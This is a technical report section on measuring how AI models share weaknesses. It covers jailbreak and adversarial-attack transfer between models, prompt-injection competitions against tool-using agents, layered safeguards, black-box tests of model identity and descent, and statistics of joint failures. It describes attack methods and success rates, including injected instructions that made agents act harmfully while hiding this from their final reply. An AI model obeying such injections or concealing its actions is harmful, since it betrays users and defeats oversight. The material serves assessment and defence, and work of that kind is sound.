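Attacks made for model B work on model A twice as often as attacks made for A work on B, but half of all generic attacks also work on A. After adjusting for how often generic attacks work on each model, the transfer rates in the two directions look about the same. The generic attacks need to be about as strong as the attacks made for A and B, since weaker ones would make the baseline too low. Attacks made for unrelated third models would be a reasonable substitute for generic attacks.

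Published rates also depend on which attacks the researchers count. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) counted only images that both models classified correctly before the attack, because an image the target already got wrong would otherwise count as a successful transfer. They also averaged the transfer rates in the two directions, which gives one similarity score per pair but hides any difference between them. Among 69 image classifiers of similar accuracy, the basic type of architecture affected this score more than any other design choice.

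Transfer rates also depend on what counts as success. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), attacks transfer much more often when any wrong answer counts than when the model must give a particular one. The number of attempts can matter even more. An attack with a 10% chance of working on each independent try will work at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time.

### Why attacks transfer

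Attacks transfer partly because models trained on similar data learn similar boundaries between categories. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied networks that recognise handwritten digits. For the average image, they found about 44 independent directions of change that fooled one network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second. In another test, the average image was 1.64 units from the first network's boundary in the direction of an attack, but the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 units apart. A change slightly larger than the minimum needed to fool one network would therefore usually fool both. Training the second network to resist attacks widened this gap to only 0.63 units.

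Tramèr and colleagues also proved that, for some kinds of data, changes calculated from the data alone, without a source model, will fool simple classifiers that are otherwise accurate. But they also constructed a set of digit images on which attacks did not transfer between two types of classifier, so two vulnerable models do not always share the same weaknesses.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separated the target's own weakness from its similarity to the source. A model's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, and its length shows how fast. Let g_A and g_B be the two models' gradients for the same input. The most damaging small change for A points along g_A. If the change has size ε, it raises B's loss by approximately

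ε × |g_B| × cos θ,

where |g_B| is the length of B's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length measures B's own sensitivity, and the angle measures how well the two models' weaknesses line up.

The angle θ between the two models' gradients is the same whichever model is attacked, but the gradients can differ in length. Suppose θ is 60 degrees, so cos θ is 0.5, and B's gradient is twice as long as A's. An attack on A then raises B's loss as much as A's, while an attack on B raises A's loss only a quarter as much as B's. Transfer rates between two models can therefore be very different in the two directions, even though their similarity is a single number. The formula also includes the size of the change, so rates from attacks of different strengths are not comparable.

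In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, attacks did more damage when the target model's gradients were more closely aligned with those of the source model, the one used to create the attack. Attacks also transferred better from source models whose loss varied little when the researchers retrained them on different samples of data.

A third proposed cause of transfer between language models is that they represent prompts in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025). They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, collected ten responses to each and had an AI judge score how harmful and useful the responses were. They measured how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would work on another. They also measured how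 similarly two models represented 10,000 harmless prompts, by how much each prompt's nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with its nearest neighbours in the other.

In every pair of models with very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other fairly well. It predicted success equally well in some pairs with dissimilar representations, so low similarity doesn't guarantee that a pair is safe. The prediction score measures only whether the same jailbreaks tend to work best on both models, so it could be high even if very few of them worked on the target model.

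Angell and colleagues then tested the cause by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, using three pairs from different families. In the pair with the largest change, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, although the training made the models' outputs more alike as well as their representations. It also gives buyers reason to be wary of a pair in which one model learned from the other's answers, even if those answers had nothing to do with safety.

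In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball and Hasrati (2025) found that transfer depended strongly on how much a request activated the model's internal signal for refusing and on how far the attack shifted the model's activations away from that signal. Similarity in meaning between prompts predicted transfer only weakly.

### Image attacks that did not transfer

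Attacks transfer between only some kinds of model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that take both images and text. They made images that caused a model to answer harmful requests. Each image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on others, even when the two models shared a language model or an image-processing component.

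Attacks transferred only between near-copies, and only partially. Among models that started from identical components and differed only in having some extra training data, an image made for one model raised another's harmfulness score from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training also weakened the attack. After a model had gone through its training data three times instead of once, an image made for the earlier version raised the score from about 30% to only about 40%.

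Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Take two networks that give the same output for every input, but suppose the second network's activations are a randomly rotated copy of the first's. Any attack on the input does equal damage to both. Now suppose an attacker changes the first network's activations directly, and someone makes the same change in the second. The damage to the second network is as likely to be negative as positive. If the representation has H numbers, the typical size of the effect, as a fraction of the damage to the first network, is about

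√(2 / (πH)),

or just over 1% when H is 4,096. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image affects this kind of model more like a direct change to its activations than like ordinary input.

Their experiments support this. Attacks written as text did transfer between models of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues had used. They made each attack for two models and tried it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher on models built on the same language model as the original two. An assessor who tested only image attacks could therefore conclude that two models had separate weaknesses when they shared serious ones in text.

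### Rates for language models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) showed that automated text attacks made for small open-weight models could also work on commercial models. The table gives success rates over 388 harmful requests. The generic prompt was simple and not tuned to any particular model, so it can serve as the baseline for the adjusted rate.

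| Target | No attack | Generic prompt | One transferred attack | Same attack, adjusted | Any of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 44% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 18% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% | 37.6% | 38% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 0% | 36.1% | 36% | 66.0% |

The adjustment matters most for GPT-4, which sometimes complied without any attack. The comparison between targets is still imperfect, because an attack on PaLM 2 counted as successful if any of eight responses was harmful. The rates also include requests for which the attack might have failed on its source model, so they are not quite transfer rates as defined above.

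More recent studies have relied on people to find attacks, and have tested agents that can use tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make agents built on 22 models break their rules. They succeeded about 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts. The organisers also tried successful attacks on other models, and found that models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to have similar weaknesses. Attacks made for almost any model worked on the least robust ones. The organisers took this as a warning that different AI systems could fail together.

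*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to attack AI agents with instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files that the agents read. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. The researchers then reran 2,679 of these attacks on the same models and two others, leaving out scenarios with images for models that could not process them. Of the attacks rerun on each model, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

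Transfer was lopsided. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Differences in how vulnerable the targets are explain some of this, but not all. Only 16% of the whole set worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with at least 44% of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5. The most likely reason is that an attack strong enough to beat the most robust model can beat most others. If so, the high rate is little evidence that Gemini and Claude are alike, and an assessor looking for shared weaknesses should compare attacks taken from models that are about equally hard to beat. Only 44 attacks in the set had beaten Opus 4.5, so a rate of 44% has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 59%.

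The imbalance matters to a buyer who pairs a robust model with a weaker one, for example by having both read the same email so that an attack must beat both. An attack made for the weaker model will rarely get past the robust one, but an attack made for the robust model will often beat both, so the robust model provides most of the protection.

Participants in the competition could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it for another, which probably inflated the transfer rates. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that between them beat nine models in 21 of the 41 scenarios. These attacks show that the models shared a weakness, but they are much weaker evidence than 63 unrelated attacks would be.

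Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model where they had first worked. If only 60% of the attacks that worked on model A work on it a second time, a 30% transfer rate to model B is half of what an exact copy of A would show. An assessor should therefore report the repeat rate alongside the transfer rate.

Most of the original 13 models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have changed the results. The attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time with reasoning off and 30% with it on. The rates are also for models from 2025. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has held it several more times since, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

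### Attacks on both models at once

Attacks made for one model at a time are a poor guide to how a combined system will hold up. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, demonstrated this with several safeguards around one model, though the same problem arises with two models. They distinguish three questions that a tester could easily confuse:

- When attackers work on each safeguard separately, do they obtain the same harmful content?
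- Do two safeguards fail on the same input?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the whole system?

In one experiment, researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and tested them with 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a separate model that screened prompts and responses, was far more effective than the rest. When attackers targeted the other six separately, the pairwise correlations between failures were 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model correlated at 0.62, because some harmful content was easier to obtain than other content. No pair of safeguards was clearly above that level, so the correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

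High transfer rates may show only that most of the targets are weak. Among the seven safeguards tested, attacks made for one usually beat the others too, but mainly because four of the seven let almost everything through. The safeguard being tested accounted for 97.7% of the variation in success rates, while the safeguard the attack was made for accounted for only 0.7%. Excluding the most effective safeguard changed these figures to 66.7% and 8.5%.

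An attacker who targeted the six weaker safeguards together succeeded 57% of the time. The expected rate, based on attacking each safeguard separately, was 47%, and the best of the six alone let through 65% of attacks. Combining them therefore gave less than half the expected benefit. With Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the combined system failed on 6.3% of attempts, compared with an expected 1.3%. These models are old and small, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems, but an attacker who can test the whole system has the same advantage against current ones.

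One model may also pass information to the other. If B reviews A's answer, B might never see the attack. The transfer rate is measured by giving both models the same input, so it could be too high or too low for such a system. Testers need to attack the system in the form people will use.

A low transfer rate applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried. The best safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment let through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of another, although the second kind used only a thirtieth as much computation. Even a truly low rate may offer little protection against a persistent attacker. If the transfer rate from A to B is 2%, someone with 100 unrelated attacks on A has about an 87% chance of at least one working on B.

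An attacker with access to both models can design one attack to beat both, without relying on transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues made single images that beat eight models at once, in about as many steps as it took to beat one. The images still had no effect on models outside the group. If an assessor had tested those eight models only with images made for one of them at a time, the models could have looked almost completely independent. A better test would give skilled attackers both models and count the attacks that beat both, though the result would still depend on the attackers' skill and how long they had.

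## Black-box tests of whether two deployed models behave alike

An assessor often has only black-box access to models A and B, as two online services that take a prompt and return text. The names on the services prove little, because a provider can change the model behind a service, or resell somebody else's, without telling users. There are three things the assessor might want to know:

- whether both services run the same model
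- whether one model descends from the other, for example through fine-tuning
- whether the two fail on the same items in the buyer's task.

Tests of identity, descent, and shared failures can give different answers. One model can behave differently on two services that give it different instructions, and two unrelated models can share most of their failures. The buyer cares about shared failures, but counting them requires an answer key, which tests of identity and descent usually don't need.

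### Comparing samples of answers

Since language models vary their answers, comparing one answer from each service would show very little. A two-sample test collects many answers from each and checks whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the distance between the two sets by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

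MMD = average similarity within service 1 + average similarity within service 2 − 2 × average similarity between the services.

They compared only answers to the same prompt, and scored similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token.

Suppose the prompt asks for a two-word weather report, and each service answers four times:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
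|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Service 1** | cold rain | cold rain | cold wind | cold snow |
| **Service 2** | light rain | light wind | light wind | light snow |

If similarity is the share of words that match in the same position, it averages 0.583 over the pairs within each service and 0.156 over the pairs across the two services. The MMD is 0.583 + 0.583 − 2 × 0.156 = 0.854.

To test whether chance could easily produce this distance, the assessor shuffles the labels that show which service gave each answer. With four answers from each service, the labels can be assigned in 70 ways. Only the real assignment and the one with the two services swapped give a distance as large as 0.854. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis that the two services behave the same at the usual 5% level.

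Larger samples have too many possible divisions to list, so the assessor tries a random selection of them, called shuffles. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which applies the same test to bacterial genes, calculates the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + the total number of shuffles).

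Matching by position can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one service answers "cold rain" or "light wind" with equal probability, and the other answers "cold wind" or "light rain" with equal probability. They never give the same answer, but each word is as common in each position for one service as for the other, so the true MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because measures that can detect every possible difference tend to need many more answers.

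The simulations used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% for models that had hidden watermarks in their text or were quantised (stored less precisely to save money). It detected every swap between different model families and about three-quarters of the swaps between versions or sizes of Llama. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the tools that agents choose.

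### Audits of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a single Llama model offered by a single provider. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, even after allowing for two common levels of numerical precision. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

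Some differences arise because a provider substitutes another model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers of well-known models and found 187 research papers that had used their services. They sent prepared queries to 24 endpoints and used the program LLMmap to match the answers to a database of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.

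In a check on six endpoints whose true models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while the MMD test wrongly flagged 5% and missed 19%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches would be expected to be false. The identity of the substitute is less certain. Two resellers' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics contest. A model that small should have done far worse, so the resellers may have been using a better model that was missing from the database.

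A matching fingerprint does not guarantee normal behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to save money.

*KBF* (2026), which builds its fingerprint from the limits of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With so few honest comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

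Honest providers also affect the answers when they choose the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. They may also add repetition penalties or hidden instructions, and they usually don't document any of these settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) set its alarm thresholds so that a range of honest configurations would rarely trigger them, then simulated a provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, adapted versions of two earlier tests never caught this provider. These were the MMD test and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which ranks each answer among many answers from a trusted copy of the model.

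API-TAIL's own method calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. It finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the fitted temperature can largely account for them, but a substitute produces individual answers that still don't fit. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The method caught the dishonest provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. It never caught the provider in one combination, where the substitute was an earlier release of the advertised model. The method requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check a closed model.

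### Detecting changes in one service

The same idea can show whether a service has changed since an earlier test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the MMD test. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable.

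Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only text, because just 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned token probabilities. The method searches for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. The method detected changes in eight of 53 endpoints over 23 days. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which a 14-billion-parameter model had replaced a model half that size.

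Both methods can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no effect on the buyer's task. An alarm is thus a good reason to recount shared failures, but weak evidence that the count has changed.

### Tests of descent

Two different models can inherit weaknesses from the same ancestor. *Stemma* (2026) counts models as related if they are identical or linked by derivation, whatever their deployment settings. Similar architecture, training or performance does not make them related.

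Many black-box tests of whether one model descends from another rely on fingerprints, patterns in a model's answers that survive fine-tuning and other ordinary changes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes untargeted fingerprints, which compare how similarly two models answer, from targeted ones, which use prompts that only the source model and its descendants should answer in a particular way. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tests five base models against about 700 suspect models and reports high detection rates with almost no false positives.

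*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) found 80–90% of true parent–child relationships using 3,000 prompts per model, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. Using more prompts revealed more true relationships but could also produce more false ones, because with enough data even a slight resemblance between unrelated models becomes statistically significant.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a formula from genetics to draw family trees. They treated each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that two models give to a continuation, then

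similarity = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²),

where the sums run over all prompts and continuations. Suppose there is one prompt, which the first model continues with "rain" 80% of the time and "wind" 20%, while the second splits 60% to 40%. Their similarity is 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52) = 0.94. Identical models would score 1, and models with no continuations in common would score 0.

Yax and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 32 answers to each of 128 prompts, comparing only the first four characters. Using mathematics prompts, they correctly reconstructed the family tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B. With coding prompts, they got the branches right but misplaced the root. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the trees mostly grouped models by family. Some older families were mixed up, probably because their models were trained on versions of the same web data, so closeness in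 the tree can reflect shared data as well as descent. The method is also less reliable for chat services, which add hidden text to the prompt.

Tests that use the models' weights can be much more conclusive. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the order of hidden units in a network layer is arbitrary. If two models started training from separate random weights, the unit in one that most resembles the first unit in the other could be anywhere in the layer. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the matching unit will usually still be first. The test matches the two models' units and calculates the probability that such a similar order would arise by chance. Among 210 pairs of models, all 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. Shuffling a copied model's units can defeat this test, so the paper also presents a more robust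 version, though its p-values are only approximate.

Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers. Models that are independent in this sense could still share most of their failures.

The study also shows that outputs can be misleading evidence of descent. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from it in next-token probabilities than two unrelated models did. A developer who knows the order of its own training data can also test for descent with the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). The method uses that order to calculate exact p-values without the other model's weights, but the tests take a lot of resources to run.

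A buyer does not always need to test whether two models are related. In the study by Kim and colleagues, text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 nearly always chose the same wrong answer, so they are a poor choice for checking each other even if they are unrelated.

### Testing for equivalence in joint failures

A sameness test cannot show how often two services fail together. It may find no difference because the sample was too small, or find a difference that has nothing to do with failures. Suppose a company resells model A as "B", with an instruction to begin every answer with a greeting. A few dozen answers would be enough to reject sameness, yet B could still fail everywhere A does. Changing the temperature could also lead the test to reject sameness while leaving most failures unchanged. In the Llama audit, the MMD between two versions of a model accounted for only 39% of the variation in how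 much their coding accuracy differed.

Similar accuracy is also poor evidence that two models behave alike. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two ways of compressing the same model. The compressed models differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other was wrong.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the two models differ by enough to matter, and the assessor needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. A small sample therefore counts against the claim of equivalence instead of in its favour. The assessor has to state the margin, the smallest difference that would matter, before running the test. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had done this.

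For a pair of models, the margin should apply to the joint failure rate. Suppose a buyer needs A and B to fail together on less than 5% of questions. Since A fails on 10%, B must be right on more than half of A's failures. The assessor assumes that the joint rate is 5% or more unless the upper 95% confidence limit is below 5%. With 40 shared failures in 1,000 questions, the measured rate is 4% but the limit is about 5.2%, so the pair fails the test. It would have passed with a margin of 6%.

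This first test has only an upper limit, because the buyer would welcome a lower joint failure rate. A two-sided equivalence test is useful when a provider replaces B and the assessor wants to know whether the old result still holds. Suppose A and the new version share 44 failures on the same 1,000 questions:

| | A and new B both fail | At least one is right |
|---|---|---|
| **A and old B both fail** | 30 | 10 |
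| **At least one is right** | 14 | 946 |

The joint failure rate has risen by 0.4 percentage points. The two versions give different results on 24 questions, which makes the standard error about 0.49 points and the 90% interval −0.4 to 1.2 points. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that a two-sided equivalence test at the 5% level amounts to checking whether this 90% interval lies within the margin. The new version passes with a margin of 2 points but fails with a margin of 1. An ordinary test would have found no significant difference, and a provider could have presented that as proof that nothing had changed.

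Reporting results for several margins shows how much the conclusion depends on the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* compared eight models' average scores using a main margin of 5 points, then repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 points.

The number of items required depends on how often the versions give different results. If they differ on 2.4% of items but have the same true joint failure rate, the assessor needs about 2,060 items for an 80% chance of passing a two-sided test with a margin of 1 point either way. Singh's planning formula would give about 1,480, which is the right number for a buyer who only needs to rule out that the new version is more than 1 point worse. With that many items, the two-sided test would pass only about 60% of the time, because the estimate can be too high or too low to pass. Halving the margin would require four times as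 many items for either test.

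## Rare and catastrophic failures

About 2,000 questions are enough to check that two models' joint failure rate has not moved by more than a percentage point. They provide almost no information about a failure that happens once in a million cases, such as both models approving a lethal drug dose. A system that handled ten million cases a day would have ten such failures daily.

The error correlation helps little here because it weights every failure equally. Suppose two of A's 100 failures are dangerous, and so are two of B's. The dangerous failures could be on the same two questions, or all on questions that only one model gets wrong. A and B share 40 failures and phi is 0.33 in both cases, but a dangerous error gets past both models only in the first.

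### Dependence among the worst results

If graders score how bad each answer is, instead of just marking it right or wrong, an assessor can check whether the models' worst results coincide. The tail dependence coefficient, λ, measures this:

λ = the limit, as u shrinks towards 0, of P(B's result is in its worst share u, given that A's result is in its worst share u).

A λ of 0.25 means that B's result is about as extreme as A's a quarter of the time, no matter how extreme the failures are.

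Two pairs of AI models can have the same correlation but very different tail dependence, λ. In a Gaussian model, the two severity scores follow bell curves linked by a correlation ρ, and λ is zero whenever ρ is below 1. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and A's result is 5 standard deviations worse than average. B's expected result is then only 2.5 standard deviations worse than average, so it would have to be another 2.5 worse by chance to match A's. This gap grows as A's result becomes more extreme, and the probability that B matches it falls toward zero.

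A Student t model multiplies both scores by a shared random factor that is occasionally large. An extreme result from A suggests that the factor was large, which makes an extreme result from B likely too. The coefficient is

λ = 2 × F(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))),

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom (a low ν makes large factors more common) and F is the cumulative Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, λ is about 0.25. Even with ρ = 0, it is about 0.08.

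The table shows how often B's result is in its worst share when A's is, with ρ = 0.5 in both models:

| Worst share | Gaussian | Student t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.4% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.45% | 25% |

The two models give nearly the same results for ordinary failures, but their results for one-in-a-million failures differ by a factor of more than 50. Failures with zero tail dependence can still be far from independent, since 0.45% is 4,500 times the rate under independence.

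A test of 1,000 questions cannot distinguish the Gaussian model from the Student t model. If a failure means a result in the worst tenth of an AI's results, a Gaussian model with ρ = 0.61 and a Student t model with ρ = 0.53 both reproduce the 40 failures that A and B share. Here ρ is the correlation between severity scores, so it is higher than phi. For one-in-a-million failures, the Gaussian model predicts that B will share 1.6% of A's failures, and the Student t model predicts 27%.

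### How often a whole group fails

A similar problem arises when a buyer adds more models, hoping that at least one will be right. Suppose every model in a group fails on 10% of items and every pair has an error correlation of one-third, like A and B. At least two simple statistical models fit these figures exactly.

In a common-shock model, a share γ of items defeats every model, and on all other items each model fails independently with probability q. The error rate and joint failure rate give two equations:

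γ + (1 − γ)q = 0.1

γ + (1 − γ)q² = 0.04.

The solution is γ = 0.036 and q = 0.067.

A difficulty-spread model gives a particular shape to Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function θ, the chance of failing on each item. If θ follows a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution, most items are very easy and a few are very hard. The mean is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.1 and the correlation is 1 / (0.2 + 1.8 + 1) = 1/3. The chance that five models all fail is

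(0.2/2) × (1.2/3) × (2.2/4) × (3.2/5) × (4.2/6) = 0.0099.

| Models in the group | All fail, common shock | All fail, difficulty spread | All fail, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 0.31% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 3.6% | 0.09% | practically never |

The rate never falls below 3.6% under the common-shock model, so a fourth AI model is a waste of money, but under the difficulty-spread model it keeps falling towards zero, though far more slowly than if the AI models failed independently. No amount of data on pairs can show which is right, because both make the same predictions for pairs.

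Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same point in their paper on grading AI audits, and credit it to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. In their example, reviewers have a 10% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.44. Nine reviewers would all miss a fault 4.6% of the time under a common-shock model, but 0.9% of the time under a model in which difficulty varies. They add that pairwise data do set an upper limit on the floor, which the common-shock model reaches. For models like A and B, the floor could therefore be anywhere from zero to 3.6%.

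Anyone who checks such figures should know that some copies of their paper have lost a square root from the formula for two reviewers. It should read

p(A and B) = p(A)p(B) + ρ√(p(A)(1 − p(A)) × p(B)(1 − p(B))).

With the root, the formula gives the 40 failures that A and B share. Without it, the answer is about 13.

In a starker example from Chen's proof that pairwise data cannot determine the all-fail rate, three models each fail half the time, and every pair is statistically independent. The three never fail together if the number of models that fail on an item is always even, but they fail together a quarter of the time if that number is always odd.

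A third model, C, can help separate the two explanations. Suppose C has the same error rate and correlations as A and B. On the 40 questions that A and B both get wrong, C should fail on about 36 under the common-shock model and about 22 under the difficulty spread. A result near 22 would rule out a large floor but not a small one. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, a floor of 1% raises the rate at which three reviewers all fail only from 3.2% to 3.3%.

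### Evidence from large groups

Results for larger groups point in different directions. Kohli's nine judges had an average error rate of 32.5% and an average correlation of 0.39. The table compares the results with what each model predicts from those two numbers:

| Out of 1,000 items | Common shock | Difficulty spread | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges wrong | 158 | 47 | 51 |
| All nine judges right | 116 | 288 | 290 |

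Variation in item difficulty fits the overlap in the judges' failures very well, but "difficulty" here means only that the judges tend to fail on the same items to varying degrees. Because human disagreement explained little of the overlap, weaknesses that the judges share could still account for much of it.

In *FinGREAT* (2026), 44 models classified 483 financial passages. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made 35 errors each and shared 27 of them, so each misclassified 77% of the passages the other got wrong. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models. A buyer who looked only at the two best models would have overestimated how often the whole group fails together.

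Chen found the opposite on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A Gaussian statistical model fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%, and one with strong tail dependence (λ = 0.69) predicted 2.6%. Chen concludes that there are some problems on which every model fails, and that pairwise statistics miss them. Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, and Chen describes no check for them on these 17 problems. They are less of a concern in Chen's programming data, which include only problems whose published solution passed the grader. All 18 models tested there failed on 5 of 63 problems, 1.7 times what the Gaussian model predicted, though five is a very small count.

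The format of a test can also hide joint failures. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and gave the questions to 18 models, all 18 failed 10 of the 79 questions that had complete results. Guessing accounts for some of the difference. If 52 models each guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is about 3 in 10 million. AI judges marked the open answers, and the number of questions that all 18 models failed ranged from 3 to 19, depending on how many judges had to accept an answer. Since even the lowest count is above zero, an assessor should not use a multiple-choice test to rule out joint failures in open-ended work.

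### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have long dealt with common-cause failures, in which several components fail at once, such as when a flood disables every pump in a building. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that are common-cause.

The common-shock model gives a beta factor for A and B of γ / p(A) = 0.036 / 0.1, or about 0.36. This means about 36 of A's 100 failures have a cause that would also make B fail. The other four shared failures are coincidences, which is why the beta factor is slightly lower than the conditional failure rate of 0.40.

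The same calculation gives about 0.95 for two agents built on the same model in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026). One agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%, and both failed on 36.3%. Some of that overlap may be due to bad handovers rather than shared weaknesses, because the figures appear to come from a test in which one agent passed its work to the other.

For programmable electronic systems of diverse design, the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives a beta factor of about 0.005 to 0.05, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. The value for A and B is about seven times the top of that range. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive a similar value, 0.46, from Kohli's panel, but warn that the transfer to AI auditing is only indicative. Kohli's judges were not auditing anything, and nobody has yet measured the beta factor of AI auditors. The comparison is a reason to doubt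 that changing vendors gives the independence expected in safety engineering, but it cannot be used to set a pass mark for AI models.

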